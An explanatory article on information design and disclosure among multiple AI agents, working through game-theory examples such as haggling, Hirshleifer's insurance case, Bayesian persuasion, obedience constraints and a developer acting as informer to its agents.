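# Information disclosure among multiple AI agents sharing an environment

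## How information changes what several agents do

Information disclosure among AI agents concerns what each agent in a shared environment learns, the source it learns from, and how that changes what all the agents do. An AI agent is a software system, now usually running on a large language model, that takes actions such as making offers, placing orders or choosing routes to pursue a goal set by a person or company. When several agents share a market or a road network, each one's results depend on what the others do, which in turn depends on what they know. Most of the theory comes from economics and statistics, where researchers developed it for traders, firms and other human decision-makers. Counterintuitively, it shows that giving everyone accurate information for free can leave everyone worse off.

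Anthropic's *Project Deal* ran a small market of AI agents for a week in December 2025. Employees in the AI company's San Francisco office told Claude, its language model, what they might like to sell or buy. Claude agents, each with $100 to spend, then posted listings, haggled with one another and struck 186 deals for goods ranging from a snowboard to a bag of ping-pong balls.

An agent in such a market needs to know things that its owner would rather keep from the other side. *Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a buyer who hopes to pay $500 but would go up to $1,000. The buyer's agent needs the higher figure to decide when to walk away, but a seller's agent with the same figure would know how far it could push the price up.

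### The parts of a game

Suppose the seller's agent names one price and the buyer's agent accepts or refuses it, with no further bargaining. The seller would accept as little as $300. The buyer would pay at most either $1,000 or $700, and the seller's agent considers the two equally likely.

The ceiling is the *state*, a fact about the environment that affects payoffs and that some agents may not know. A *payoff* is what an agent gets from the outcome. Here the seller's side gets the price minus $300, the buyer's side gets the ceiling minus the price, and both get nothing if there is no sale. A *strategy* is a plan for what an agent will do after anything it might observe, such as "accept any price up to the ceiling". An *equilibrium* is a set of strategies in which no agent gains by changing only its own strategy, given what it knows.

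At a price of $700, the sale is certain and the seller's side earns $400. At $1,000, the seller's side would earn $700, but the sale would happen only half the time, for an average of $350. In equilibrium, the seller's agent therefore asks $700, and a buyer with a $1,000 ceiling gains $300.

A *signal* is anything an agent observes that changes its beliefs about the state or about other agents. If the seller's agent receives a signal that reveals the exact ceiling, it asks for that amount. The sale still always happens, but the buyer's side gains nothing from it. Averaged over the two ceilings, the signal shifts $150 from buyer to seller, and *welfare*, the sum of the payoffs, stays at $550.

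The result changes if the low ceiling is $500 instead of $700. A seller's agent that doesn't know the ceiling then does best to ask for $1,000, and half the time it loses a sale that could have benefited both sides. Telling it the ceiling prevents those losses and raises welfare from $350 to $450, although the whole increase goes to the seller. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, trace bargaining failures among AI agents to this trade-off between asking for better terms and risking a refusal. They argue that more capable AI may not remove the problem, because its cause is the agents' incentives and not a lack of skill.

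The usual formal description separates the game from what the agents know when they play it. *Information Design* (Bergemann and Morris, 2019) defines a "basic game" by the agents, the actions open to each, the probabilities of the states, and a payoff function u<sub>i</sub>(a, θ) that gives agent i's payoff for every combination of actions a and every state θ. A separate "information structure" lists the signals each agent may receive and how likely each combination of signals is in each state. One can then hold the game fixed and change only who knows what, as in the two haggling examples.

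### How information reaches an agent

Sometimes an outside party, the *informer*, supplies the agents' information. The informer is perhaps the developer of the agents or the operator of the market. It follows a *disclosure policy*, a rule that fixes the signal each agent receives in each state. Bergemann and Morris assume *commitment*, meaning that the informer fixes its policy before the state is settled and cannot change it afterwards. The informer does not need to know the state. For example, a doctor who orders a diagnostic test chooses how much the test will reveal without knowing what the patient has. The joint patterns of states and actions that an informer can bring about are called Bayes correlated equilibria, and they can be described exactly.

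Agents can also reveal things to each other. A buyer's agent might state the highest price it will pay, prove that it has another offer, or bluff. Hammond and colleagues treat this as the decentralised counterpart of an informer's policy, because each agent decides for itself, without a mediator, what to disclose, and does so when disclosure serves its own ends. Both can occur in the same setting. In the trading and bargaining experiments of Erdogan and colleagues, the prompt fixes what each agent knows at the start, and the agents may then reveal more in conversation.

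An agent can also learn by watching what others did, which can matter even when nobody intends to communicate. The watcher does not always benefit. Bertschinger, Wolpert and colleagues (2014), in *Value of information in noncooperative games*, point to games with a first-mover advantage, in which seeing the first mover's choice hurts the second mover.

In a textbook example, two sellers' agents each decide how many units of the same good to bring to a market, at no cost, and the price per unit is 12 minus the total they bring. If neither sees the other's choice, in equilibrium each brings 4, the price is 4, and each earns 16. If the second agent sees the first one's choice before making its own, and the first knows this, the first brings 6 because it can work out that the second's best reply is then only 3. The price drops to 3, and the first agent earns 18 while the second earns 9. The second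 agent earns less because the first knows that it will look. If it looked in secret, the first would still bring 4 and the second would still earn 16.

### What a lone agent can do with information

This cannot happen to an agent whose results depend only on its own choice and the state. The statistician David Blackwell made this precise in *Comparison of Experiments* (1951), which treats any observation as an experiment whose result has different probabilities in different states. One experiment is more informative than another if, in every decision problem, a decision-maker with the first can attain any expected loss attainable with the second.

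An agent is deciding whether to buy a used laptop that is equally likely to work or to be faulty. It gains $200 if it buys a working laptop and loses $200 if it buys a faulty one. A test gives the right answer 90% of the time. A worse test takes the first test's result and flips it at random one time in four, so it is right 70% of the time. Statisticians call the worse test a *garbling* of the better one. An agent that buys only after a good result expects to gain $80 with the better test and $40 with the garbled one. With no test, its expected gain is zero.

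An agent with the better test can copy any plan open to an agent with the worse test by randomly flipping its own result one time in four. It can also ignore the test completely. More information therefore only adds to the available plans, so an agent that picks the best one does at least as well on average as it would with less information.

Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel (2021), in *Comparison of Information Structures for Zero-Sum Games*, state the full theorem. With finitely many states and results, experiment 2 is a garbling of experiment 1 if some added noise Q′ satisfies

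Q<sub>2</sub>(y′ | x) = Σ<sub>y</sub> Q′(y′ | y) Q<sub>1</sub>(y | x),

where x is the state and Q<sub>1</sub> and Q<sub>2</sub> give the probability of each result in that state. Experiment 1 is at least as good as experiment 2 in every decision problem exactly when this holds. The copying argument proves one direction. The converse is harder, and in 1951 Blackwell could prove it only for two states. Blackwell (1953), in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, gave a new proof of the general result that also covers experiments with infinitely many possible outcomes.

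The guarantee applies only to a decision-maker that uses its information optimally. An agent that misreads a signal, or lets it distract it from something more important, can do worse than if it had never received the signal.

### Why several agents can lose

The copying argument breaks down when there is a second agent, because the other agent's behaviour can change too. Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel illustrate this with a game about a card that is equally likely to be red or black. Player 1 guesses the colour aloud, then player 2 guesses. If they name the same colour, each gets $2. If they differ, whoever is right gets $6 and the other gets nothing.

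When neither player knows the card's colour, player 2 does best by contradicting player 1, because a 50% chance of $6 is better than a certain $2. Each player then expects $3. When both have seen the card, both name its true colour and each gets $2, so knowing the colour reduces their combined expected payoff from $6 to $4. Neither player can restore the earlier result by ignoring the card, because a player who guesses blindly against an informed opponent gets $2 when right and nothing when wrong.

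Neyman (1991), in *The positive value of information*, objected that such comparisons are between equilibria of two different games, so the information itself may not be to blame. If both versions are part of one larger game, and the other players do not have complete information about which version they are in, then a player whose own information improves cannot end up worse off. The market with the secret peek fits this result. The objection is sound, but it is of limited use to anyone who runs a shared environment, because agents there often know what the others can see.

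In some games, extra information cannot hurt the agent that receives it. In a zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss, a player's equilibrium payoff equals the most it can guarantee itself whatever the opponent does, and extra information cannot reduce that guarantee. Extra information also cannot hurt a team whose members all want the same thing, since they can agree on the best joint plan and ignore any information that doesn't help. *Positive value of information in games* (Bassan, Gossner and colleagues, 2003) found a broader condition under which all agents benefit from more information: with that information, the game must have a single Pareto payoff profile, meaning only one combination of payoffs that nobody could improve on without hurting someone else. Haggling over a price fails that condition, since every price both sides would accept divides the gains differently.

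### When news destroys insurance

The best-known case of harmful public information comes from the economist Jack Hirshleifer. In a simple version, one of two farms will harvest 100 units and the other nothing, and each is equally likely to get the harvest. An agent acts for each farm, and its utility is the square root of what the farm ends up with, so the first few units matter much more than the last few.

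Before anyone knows which farm is lucky, both agents will sign a contract to pool the harvest. Each is then sure of 50 units, which gives a utility of √50, or about 7.07. Suppose instead that a perfectly accurate forecast reveals the lucky farm before they sign. The lucky agent refuses, because pooling would mean giving up half its harvest. It gets a utility of √100 = 10 and the other agent gets 0, so the expected utility of each, judged before the announcement, falls to 5. The forecast adds no corn and removes the chance to share the risk. Each agent would give up to 25 of its 50 units to stop the announcement, since √25 is also 5.

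If only one agent hears the forecast, and does so in secret, it signs when its farm is the unlucky one and refuses when its farm is the lucky one. Its expected utility rises to about 8.54, while the other agent's falls to about 3.54. If the other agent knows that the first has heard the forecast, it will take a willingness to sign as proof that its own farm is the lucky one, and it will refuse. Both agents' expected utilities are then back at 5, which leaves the informed agent worse off than if it had not heard the forecast.

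*The Private and Social Value of Information* (Hirshleifer, 1971) compares private and public information in a market where everyone starts with the same claims to present and future corn. If a single trader learns next year's state early, he can sell claims that will turn out worthless, which raises his expected utility from 9.54 to 10.21, or to 10.88 if he also speculates on the coming price change. If everyone learns the state at the same time, prices move, nobody has a reason to trade, and expected utility stays at 9.54. Hirshleifer concluded that when people start with different holdings, risk-averse traders would pay an outsider not to reveal the state until they had traded.

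Whether the harm occurs depends on when the news arrives. News is harmless if it arrives after the agents have signed a contract that covers it. News that arrives in time to change production can help. In Hirshleifer's model, people who learn the coming state can invest in the crop that will pay off in it, but they have to weigh that gain against the lost insurance. *The Two Faces of Information* combines both effects in one model, in which people who know more can protect themselves better but can trade less of their risk. It derives conditions under which even free and precise public information is undesirable.

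Economists call the loss the Hirshleifer effect, though Hatchondo (2005), in *The Value of Information with Heterogeneous Agents and Partially Revealing Prices*, credits Jacques Drèze with noticing the possibility first. Hatchondo also cites a survey of families with a hereditary breast and ovarian cancer mutation, in which 57% of the relatives interviewed declined a free genetic test, partly because they feared losing health insurance.

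### Who else knows, and which way agents pull

A signal is *public* if all agents see it and know that all see it, and *private* if not. Sending everyone the same message separately does not make it public. Suppose two companies' agents can switch to a new payment format that works only if both switch. If each gets a private note that the format is ready, neither knows whether the other got one, so each may not switch. If both can see the announcement being made to both of them, each knows that the other has the information too.

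The payment format is a case of *strategic complements*, where one agent's action makes the same action more attractive to others. Two delivery agents choosing between roads face *strategic substitutes*, where one agent's action makes the same action less attractive to others. So do the two sellers above, since every unit one brings lowers the price for the other. A public signal that a road is clear may lead enough agents to take it that it fills up. According to Bergemann and Morris, an informer does best with public signals if it wants the agents' actions to match perfectly, and with private signals otherwise.

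What should an informer tell each agent, and why should the agents believe it? When do agents gain by revealing what they know, withholding it or watching one another, and who is worse off as a result? The answers all assume that agents reach an equilibrium. Do language models and pricing algorithms, many of which learn by trial and error, come close to one?

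## Choosing what each agent is told

An informer cannot change the basic game, but it can choose a disclosure policy. For each possible policy, it predicts how the agents will play once they receive their signals, then picks the policy whose predicted play scores highest on its own objective. That objective might be the agents' welfare, the informer's profit, or the number of agents who take a certain action.

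Economists call this problem *information design*, and Hammond and colleagues list it among the promising ways to reduce the dangers that arise when AI agents know different things. The hard part is predicting how the agents will act, because they know which policy the informer chose and interpret their signals accordingly.

### Persuading one agent

In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) imagine a prosecutor who wants a judge to convict a defendant, whether or not the defendant is guilty. Both initially believe that the probability of guilt is 0.3. The judge wants to reach the correct verdict, so she convicts only if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor decides how to investigate, such as which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to order, but the law requires him to report everything he finds.

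Without an investigation, the judge always acquits. If the investigation always reveals the truth, she convicts the 30% of defendants who are guilty. The prosecutor does best with an investigation that incriminates every guilty defendant and three in seven innocent ones. Out of 100 defendants, it incriminates all 30 who are guilty and 30 of the 70 who are innocent. A judge who sees an incriminating result therefore considers guilt and innocence equally likely, and she convicts. The prosecutor gets 60 convictions even though the judge knows that 70 of the defendants are innocent and why he chose this investigation.

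If the investigation implicated a 31st innocent defendant, its result would no longer justify a conviction, and the prosecutor would get none. The judge gains nothing from the investigation, because she reaches the right verdict in 70 cases out of 100, the same as if she acquitted everyone.

The agent's later beliefs must average out to its starting belief, which limits persuasion. The judge starts at 0.3 and ends up at 0.5 with probability 0.6 or at 0 with probability 0.4, and 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that this is the only limit, because every distribution of beliefs with the right average has a signal that produces it.

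This makes it possible to find the best policy from a graph of the informer's payoff against the agent's belief. The prosecutor's payoff, for example, is 0 for beliefs below 0.5 and 1 for beliefs of 0.5 or more. The informer can reach any point on a straight line between two points on the graph by splitting the starting belief into the beliefs at the line's two ends. The most it can get is therefore the height, at the starting belief, of the lowest concave (dome-shaped) curve that never dips below the graph. For the prosecutor, that curve rises in a straight line from 0 at belief 0 to 1 at belief 0.5, so a starting belief of 0.3 gives a payoff of 0.6. The informer does best to reveal nothing if the original graph is already concave, and everything if it is convex (bowl-shaped).

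All of this assumes that the sender commits to a disclosure rule before seeing the information. If a prosecutor could hide a result after seeing it, the judge would be more suspicious. However, *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (2025) finds general conditions under which a sender who decides what to reveal after seeing the information can do as well as one who commits in advance.

### Turning signals into recommendations

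In the courtroom, the two results work as advice to convict or to acquit. An informer can rewrite any policy as advice in this way. Suppose a shopping agent may receive any of ten product reports, and six of them lead it to buy. The informer can replace those six with the single message "buy". The agent found buying best after each of the six, so it still finds buying best when it knows only that one of them would have arrived, and it acts as before in every state.

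Economists call this argument the *revelation principle*. It also works for several agents if the informer relabels each agent's signals separately, because the joint pattern of states and actions stays the same. Extra detail can only make the informer's task harder, because an agent that can tell the six reports apart must be willing to buy after each one, while an agent that hears only "buy" must be willing to buy on average across them.

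Bergemann and Morris state that the argument assumes a single informer that can choose any policy, agents that use information without effort, and an interaction that happens only once. It also assumes that the agents play the equilibrium the informer intends.

### Obedience with several agents

An agent follows a recommendation only if doing so is in its interest, given what the recommendation implies about the state and about the other agents. Write ψ(θ) for the probability of state θ, and σ(a<sub>i</sub>, a<sub>−i</sub> | θ) for the probability that the policy recommends action a<sub>i</sub> to agent i and actions a<sub>−i</sub> to everyone else in that state. For agents with no private information of their own, the *obedience constraint* is

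Σ<sub>a<sub>−i</sub>, θ</sub> ψ(θ) σ(a<sub>i</sub>, a<sub>−i</sub> | θ) [u<sub>i</sub>(a<sub>i</sub>, a<sub>−i</sub>, θ) − u<sub>i</sub>(a<sub>i</sub>′, a<sub>−i</sub>, θ)] ≥ 0

for every agent i, every action a<sub>i</sub> that the informer might recommend to it, and every alternative a<sub>i</sub>′. The square brackets hold what the agent gains by obeying instead of switching, when the others obey. The factors in front weight each case by how often it comes with this recommendation. To turn these weights into the agent's actual beliefs, one would divide them all by the total probability of the recommendation, but that number is the same on both sides of the comparison and drops out.

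A policy that satisfies every obedience constraint is a *Bayes correlated equilibrium*. Bergemann and Morris show that an informer can bring about a joint pattern of states and actions exactly when that pattern is a Bayes correlated equilibrium. If there is only one possible state, the definition reduces to the older idea of a correlated equilibrium, in which signals only coordinate actions. For example, a driver who sees a green traffic light learns nothing about the road but can infer that the cross traffic has a red light.

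Each constraint applies to a weighted sum of the probabilities σ. The informer's average score, Σ ψ(θ) σ(a | θ) v(a, θ), where v is the informer's payoff, is also a weighted sum of them. Finding the best policy is therefore a *linear programme*, which means maximising one weighted sum subject to constraints on others, and standard software can solve it. With two agents, two actions each and two states, there are eight probabilities to choose and four obedience constraints.

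The set of Bayes correlated equilibria does not depend on the informer's objective, so an analyst can compute the set first and apply an objective later. Bergemann and Morris stress that the set is also useful when there is no informer. An analyst who knows the game but not what the players have learnt can still conclude that, if they play an equilibrium, the outcome must lie in the set.

### Two firms deciding whether to invest

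Bergemann and Morris illustrate the method with two firms that each decide whether to invest. The state is good or bad with equal odds, and neither firm knows which. A firm that invests alone gains 0.5 in the good state and loses 1 in the bad one. If both invest, each firm's payoff changes by e. A firm that stays out gets 0. The informer, perhaps a government, wants as much investment as possible in either state. Without a signal, a firm that expects to invest alone would lose 0.25 on average by investing.

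The informer should always recommend investment to both firms in the good state, since investing there is profitable and makes the recommendation more attractive. What remains is how often to recommend it in the bad state. Let p be the probability that a given firm hears "invest" in the bad state, and r the probability that both do. For a firm that hears "invest", the good state contributes ½(0.5 + e) to the obedience constraint and the bad state contributes ½(−p + er). The sum must not be negative, which gives

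p ≤ 0.5 + e + er.

The recommendation to stay out causes no trouble. It goes out only in the bad state, where investing loses money.

When e = 0, the firms don't affect each other and the limit is p = 0.5. Each firm gains 0.5 in the good state and loses 1 in the bad one, so the recommendation is worth following only if the informer gives it at most half as often in the bad state as in the good one.

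With e = 0.2, the firms' actions are strategic complements. If the informer makes a public recommendation, both firms hear "invest" or neither does, so r = p. Each firm then gains 0.7 in the good state and loses only 0.8 in the bad one. It breaks even when 0.7 = 0.8p, which gives p = 0.875.

With e = −0.2, the actions are strategic substitutes. Under a public recommendation, each firm gains 0.3 in the good state and loses 1.2 in the bad one, so p can be at most 0.3 / 1.2 = 0.25. The informer does better by never recommending investment to both firms in the bad state. In that state, it recommends investment to only the first firm with probability 0.3, only the second with probability 0.3, and neither with probability 0.4. A firm that invests in the bad state then always invests alone and loses 1 instead of 1.2, so p rises to 0.3.

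The table gives the highest obedient value of p for three ways of combining the two firms' recommendations in the bad state.

| Change in each payoff if both invest (e) | Both or neither | Drawn independently | As little overlap as possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.875 | 0.842 | 0.833 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| −0.2 | 0.25 | 0.284 | 0.3 |

The informer in this example wants each firm to invest as often as possible, and it matches or separates their actions only because doing so loosens the obedience constraint. In the bad state, investing together reduces each firm's loss when e is positive and increases it when e is negative, so public signals work better here for complements and private signals for substitutes. The private policy also relies on the firms not sharing their signals, because a firm told to invest would know that the state was bad if it learnt that the other had not been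 told to.

An informer can also care about the pattern of actions for its own sake. Suppose e = 0 and the government only needs one of the firms to invest. It can recommend investment to both firms in the good state and to one, chosen by coin toss, in the bad state. A firm told to invest breaks even by doing so, because it always gets that recommendation in the good state and gets it half the time in the bad one. At least one firm therefore always invests. With public signals, the firms always share the same belief, and the government can get at least one to invest only 75% of the time.

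### Who gains from the policy

Under each policy that pushes p to its limit, the firms' expected profit is zero, because they break even on average when they hear "invest" and earn nothing when they stay out. If the informer simply revealed the state, each firm would earn 0.35 on average when e = 0.2. The informer has used the whole value of its information to induce investments that the firms would otherwise have refused.

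An informer that cares only about the firms' welfare can also have reason to withhold some information. Bergemann and Morris add a benefit that each firm receives whenever the other one invests. A firm's own choice doesn't affect this benefit, so the benefit doesn't change what the firm chooses. Take e = 0 and a benefit of 2. If the informer reveals the state, both firms invest only when it is good, and each earns ½(0.5 + 2) = 1.25 on average. If the informer also recommends investment in half of the bad cases, each firm breaks even on its own investments, but the other firm now invests 75% of the time, so each earns 2 × 0.75 = 1.5. With a single agent whose goals the informer shares, full disclosure is always at least as good as anything else.

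### What the agents already know

An informer has less influence over agents that have other sources of information. Bergemann and Morris return to the case of a single firm and give the firm its own test, which is correct with probability q. The informer can tailor its recommendation to the test result.

At q = 0.8, a favourable test alone is enough to make the firm invest, and in the bad state this happens 20% of the time. After an unfavourable test, the firm puts the chance of a good state at only 0.2. The informer can then get the firm to invest in the bad state at most one time in eight, since 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.8 × ⅛. In total, the firm invests in the bad state with probability at most 0.2 + 0.8 × ⅛ = 0.3, compared with 0.5 for a firm without a test. At q = 1, the informer has no influence. A test that is right only 60% of the time doesn't reduce how often the informer can get the firm to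 invest in the bad state, because the firm wouldn't invest on that test alone.

Bergemann and Morris prove a general version for many players. Giving the agents more initial information, in the sense of "more informative" that suits games, never enlarges the set of outcomes an informer can bring about, and in some games shrinks it. Extra information adds obedience constraints because each agent must be willing to follow the informer's recommendation in more situations. This is compatible with Blackwell's theorem, which concerns what an agent can achieve for itself, not what an informer can get it to do.

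The calculation is harder if the informer cannot see what the agents already know. It can ask them, but then the policy must also give them a reason to answer truthfully. If it doesn't ask, it has to send each agent a recommendation for every piece of information the agent might hold. When agents can choose among several sources of signals, as in the repeated games in *Informational Design of Dynamic Multi-Agent System* (Zhang and Zhu, 2021), the policy must also give them a reason to choose the informer's signals.

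### When agents play a worse equilibrium

The calculations so far assume that the informer chooses the equilibrium as well as the signals. With one agent, this means breaking ties in the informer's favour, but it is a much stronger assumption when there are several agents.

With e = 0.2 and p = 0.875, a firm that hears the public recommendation to invest puts the chance of a good state at about 53%. If it expects the other firm to invest, it breaks even by investing. If it expects the other firm to stay out, investing loses 0.2 on average, so it stays out too. There is therefore another equilibrium in which both firms ignore the recommendation and nobody invests, even when the state is good. Making the recommendation slightly more cautious, with p = 0.8, doesn't remove this equilibrium, because a firm still loses on average by investing alone.

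An informer restricted to public signals can rule out the bad equilibrium only by making investment worthwhile for a firm investing alone, which requires p to be just below 0.5. The informer therefore achieves much less than it could if each firm trusted the other to cooperate.

The gap can be even wider in another of Bergemann and Morris's examples, where investing together is profitable in both states, but a firm that invests alone in the bad state loses 1. The good state is rare, and one firm knows which state has occurred. If the informer can choose the equilibrium, it can say nothing and both firms will always invest. If the firms instead play the equilibrium that is worst for the informer, and a successful investment pays 0.5, private signals can make both firms invest up to about twice as often as the good state occurs, compared with one and a half times for public signals.

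In *On Information Design in Games*, Mathevet, Perego and Taneva treat the informer as choosing the agents' beliefs, including their beliefs about what other agents believe. This approach extends Kamenica and Gentzkow's graph method to games and works under various assumptions about which equilibrium the agents play. They use it to compute the informer's best policy in an investment game where the agents play the equilibrium that is worst for the informer.

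*Implementation via Information Design in Binary-Action Supermodular Games* (Morris, Oyama and Takahashi, 2024) gives a general test, called *sequential obedience*, for games in which each agent has two actions and the actions are complements. The informer must be able to order the agents, possibly at random, so that each agent strictly gains by taking the recommended action even if it expects only the agents ahead of it to take theirs. There must also be at least one state, such as the good state in the two-firm example, in which the action is best for every agent regardless of what the others do.

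When a coin toss decides the order of two firms, a firm that hears "invest" has an even chance of being second, so it expects half of the 0.2 bonus. Investing is then worth 0.6 to it in the good state and −0.9 in the bad one, so it strictly gains if 0.9p is less than 0.6. The informer can bring p as close to ⅔ as it likes, even if the firms play the worst equilibrium. This is less than 0.875 but more than the 0.5 that public signals can guarantee.

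The firms still act at the same time, and the order exists only in the informer's calculation. The informer can lead the firms to reason in that order by sending them private numbers. Whenever it wants investment, it draws two neighbouring numbers from a long list and gives one to each firm at random. It uses the pair 1 and 2 only in the good state, so a firm that receives 1 knows that the state is good and invests whatever the other does. A firm that receives 2 thinks there is about an even chance that the other has 1 and will invest, which is enough for it to invest too. A firm that receives 3 reasons the same way about a firm that has 2, and so on up the list. Bergemann and Morris build a similar chain for their example with the rare good state.

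This changes the earlier conclusion about complements. Public signals are best if the informer can count on the firms to play the good equilibrium. Otherwise private signals do better, even though either both firms still invest or neither does. Morris and colleagues show that such all-or-nothing outcomes remain optimal when agents' payoffs differ somewhat, provided that the gains from switching agents one by one add up to the same total in any order. The chain of numbers is demanding, since each agent has to trust several steps of the other's reasoning.

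With substitutes, the difficulty disappears in this example. When e = −0.2 and p is slightly below 0.3, a firm that hears "invest" gains a little if the other firm obeys and more if the other firm stays out. Investing is the best choice in both cases, so there is no bad equilibrium.

*Informational Puts* (2024) studies another remedy for complements, an informer that keeps supplying information as play unfolds. In its model, this makes the best outcome that any equilibrium could deliver the only equilibrium outcome.

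An informer with money can also offer a guarantee. In the public case, it could promise to pay one firm slightly more than 0.2 if that firm invests and the other does not. The first firm then has no reason not to invest, so the other can safely invest too, and the informer never has to pay. With this promise, p can again come close to 0.875. Morris and colleagues relate sequential obedience to such "divide-and-conquer" contracts, though a guarantee goes beyond choosing what the agents know because it changes their payoffs.

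### When the best policy is too hard to compute

A computer can solve a linear programme quickly relative to its size, but in information design the programme can be very large, because the policy needs a probability for every combination of actions in every state. Two agents with two actions each have four combinations, and thirty such agents have more than a billion. The number of states can also be very large, since 20 separate yes-or-no facts make about a million states.

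A large problem may still have a shortcut. Bergemann and Morris point to a 2017 survey in which the computer scientist Shaddin Dughmi emphasises that the structure of the payoffs determines which algorithms work and how hard the optimum is to compute. In practice, then, the difficulty depends on whether the particular environment has a structure that the informer can exploit.

Symmetry is the easiest to use. If the agents are interchangeable and the informer does not favour any of them, renaming the agents in a good policy gives an equally good policy, and so does averaging over all the renamings. The informer then only has to choose how many agents should act, and can pick which ones at random. For thirty agents with two actions each, this reduces the number of probabilities in each state from about a billion to 31. Bergemann and Morris use the same argument to simplify the two-firm example.

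Morris and colleagues' result offers another shortcut for complements with a worst-case equilibrium. Under their conditions, the informer can treat the group almost like a single agent. It adds up each agent's gain from switching to the desired action, with the agents switching one at a time. In the two-firm example with e = 0.2, the total is 0.5 + 0.7 = 1.2 in the good state and −1 − 0.8 = −1.8 in the bad one. The informer always recommends the action in states with a positive total. It then adds states with negative totals, starting with those whose totals are smallest in size relative to what the informer gains, until the average total reaches zero. Here it can recommend the action in the bad state with probability 1.2 / 1.8, which is again ⅔.

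The graph method that works well for the prosecutor is less helpful with many agents. A judge's belief about guilt is a single number, but an agent in a game also has beliefs about the others' beliefs, and about what they think it believes. Bergemann and Morris note that even with one agent, the method often needs special structure to produce an answer. When the problem lacks such structure, the informer can learn a policy by trial and error instead of solving the problem exactly, as Lin, Li and colleagues (2023) do in *Information Design in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. However, agents that are learning at the same time may come to ignore the informer's signals.

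## The developer as informer

For AI agents, the informer is usually the company that trained the model (the developer) or the company that put it to use (the deployer). In the theory, the informer can commit to a policy that every agent knows, can send signals that stay private, and has no rivals, but a real developer may have none of these advantages.

### What a developer can tell its agents

A developer can reach the most agents through training data, because every agent built on a model has learnt from the same data, including agents that bargain against each other. That makes training close to a public signal, although an agent can count on another agent knowing the same facts only if it knows which model the other runs on. Training is also too slow for passing on the same day's prices.

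The system prompt, the instructions a deployer places before a conversation, is the natural channel for private signals because it can differ between agents and change by the minute. Memory is similar. Software saves notes from earlier sessions and feeds them back to the agent, and the deployer can edit those notes, delete them or share them among several agents. Access to tools informs an agent indirectly, since a deployer that provides a price feed, for example, decides what the agent can look up without knowing what the agent will find. Any of these channels can also carry facts about other agents, such as whom they work for or what their instructions are.

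A developer often knows things its agents don't because it runs many of them at once. It may hold logs of thousands of negotiations, while each agent has seen only its own. It may know that two agents share an owner, or that today's market is a test. The developer also lacks some information that agents have. *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (Tian, 2026) models an agent that privately knows its own objective, abilities, beliefs and sources of information. The designer has to set rules under which the agent gains by reporting these truthfully, and can also gather evidence by monitoring the agent.

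The developer can publish its monitoring results or any garbled version of them, but nothing more informative. This is a tighter limit than Kamenica and Gentzkow's, under which the agent's later beliefs only have to average out to its starting belief. If two states are equally likely and the developer's evaluation identifies each correctly 80% of the time, no disclosure policy based on it can make an agent more than 80% sure of either.

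A developer can't always control who receives the information it discloses. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (Mattsson, Berker et al., 2026) studies an AI that advises a defender in a zero-sum game but cannot tell the defender from the attacker, so both can get the same advice. In almost all such games, an attacker who knows the defender's best strategy can work out his own by solving a set of linear equations, which computer scientists believe is easier than solving the game from scratch. In those games, advice that always gives the defender her best strategy therefore also lets the attacker find his. The AI can avoid this problem by vetting its users or encrypting its advice, but a developer that sells one model to both sides of a market faces the same problem with anything it teaches the model in training.

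### Why an agent would believe the developer

*Incentive Compatibility for AI Alignment in Sociotechnical Systems* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2024) proposes using Bayesian persuasion to align AI systems, with a human as the sender and the AI as the receiver. It assumes that both start with the same beliefs and that the AI observes the disclosure policy the human chose. Whether the human will stick to that policy also matters.

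In the investment example with a single agent, the agent gains 0.5 by investing in the good state and loses 1 by investing in the bad one. A developer that announces a policy and cannot depart from it can recommend investment in every good state and half of the bad ones, so the agent invests 75% of the time.

Without commitment, the developer would always recommend investing, even when the state is bad. The agent expects this, so it ignores the recommendation and never invests. The developer does better if it can prove that the state is good, perhaps by letting the agent read the underlying data. It then supplies the proof whenever the state is good, and the agent takes silence to mean that the state is bad. As a result, the agent invests 50% of the time.

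Experience can partly replace a binding promise. If the agent learns the state after each round and remembers it, a developer that claims to recommend investment only in the good state is caught the first time it cheats. Cheating gains the developer one extra investment now, but if the agent never trusts it again, the developer loses half an investment, on average, in every later round. The developer therefore does better by being honest if it values each round at least two-thirds as much as the one before it.

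This supports the 50% outcome but not the more profitable 75% one. Under the 75% policy, the developer is supposed to recommend investment in half of the bad states, so a single bad recommendation doesn't prove that it broke the policy. The agent has to estimate from a long record how often the developer recommends investment in bad states, and even after a hundred bad states the estimate could easily be off by ten percentage points.

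Reputation is even harder to build with language-model agents, because many of them start each session with no memory of earlier ones. They know about the developer's past honesty only through training or stored notes, and the developer or deployer controls both. A developer that wants its agents to trust its record would need a record that it cannot rewrite. It has to create the commitment that Bergemann and Morris can assume from the start, as can Tian, whose designer fixes its rewards, permissions and use of monitoring evidence in advance for the whole relationship.

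### A helper that cannot keep quiet

Good intentions don't make up for a lack of commitment. Mattsson and colleagues give an example in which a defender is equally likely to be strong or weak, and an attacker chooses a major attack, a minor attack or no attack. Each cell of the table gives the defender's payoff, then the attacker's.

| Attacker's choice | Against a strong defender | Against a weak defender |
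|---|---|---|
| Major attack | 0, −2 | −10, 3 |
| Minor attack | 2, 1 | 2, 2 |
| No attack | 3, 2 | 3, 0 |

An attacker who doesn't know the defender's type expects a payoff of 0.5 from a major attack, 1.5 from a minor one and 1 from staying away, so he makes the minor attack. The defender then gets 2.

We now add an AI that knows the defender's type, can prove it publicly, and always chooses the message that is best for the defender. When the defender is strong, the AI proves it, because the attacker then stays away and the defender gets 3 instead of 2. The attacker therefore infers from silence that the defender is weak and launches a major attack. The defender gets 3 when strong and −10 when weak. The two types are equally likely, so the average is −3.5.

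The proposition claims only that in some games that are not zero-sum, a helpful AI makes the defender worse off on average across the two types. A strong defender gains from the AI's presence. A weak one loses, because it needed the AI to stay silent about strong defenders as well. If the AI could commit in advance to saying nothing, the defender would get 2 again.

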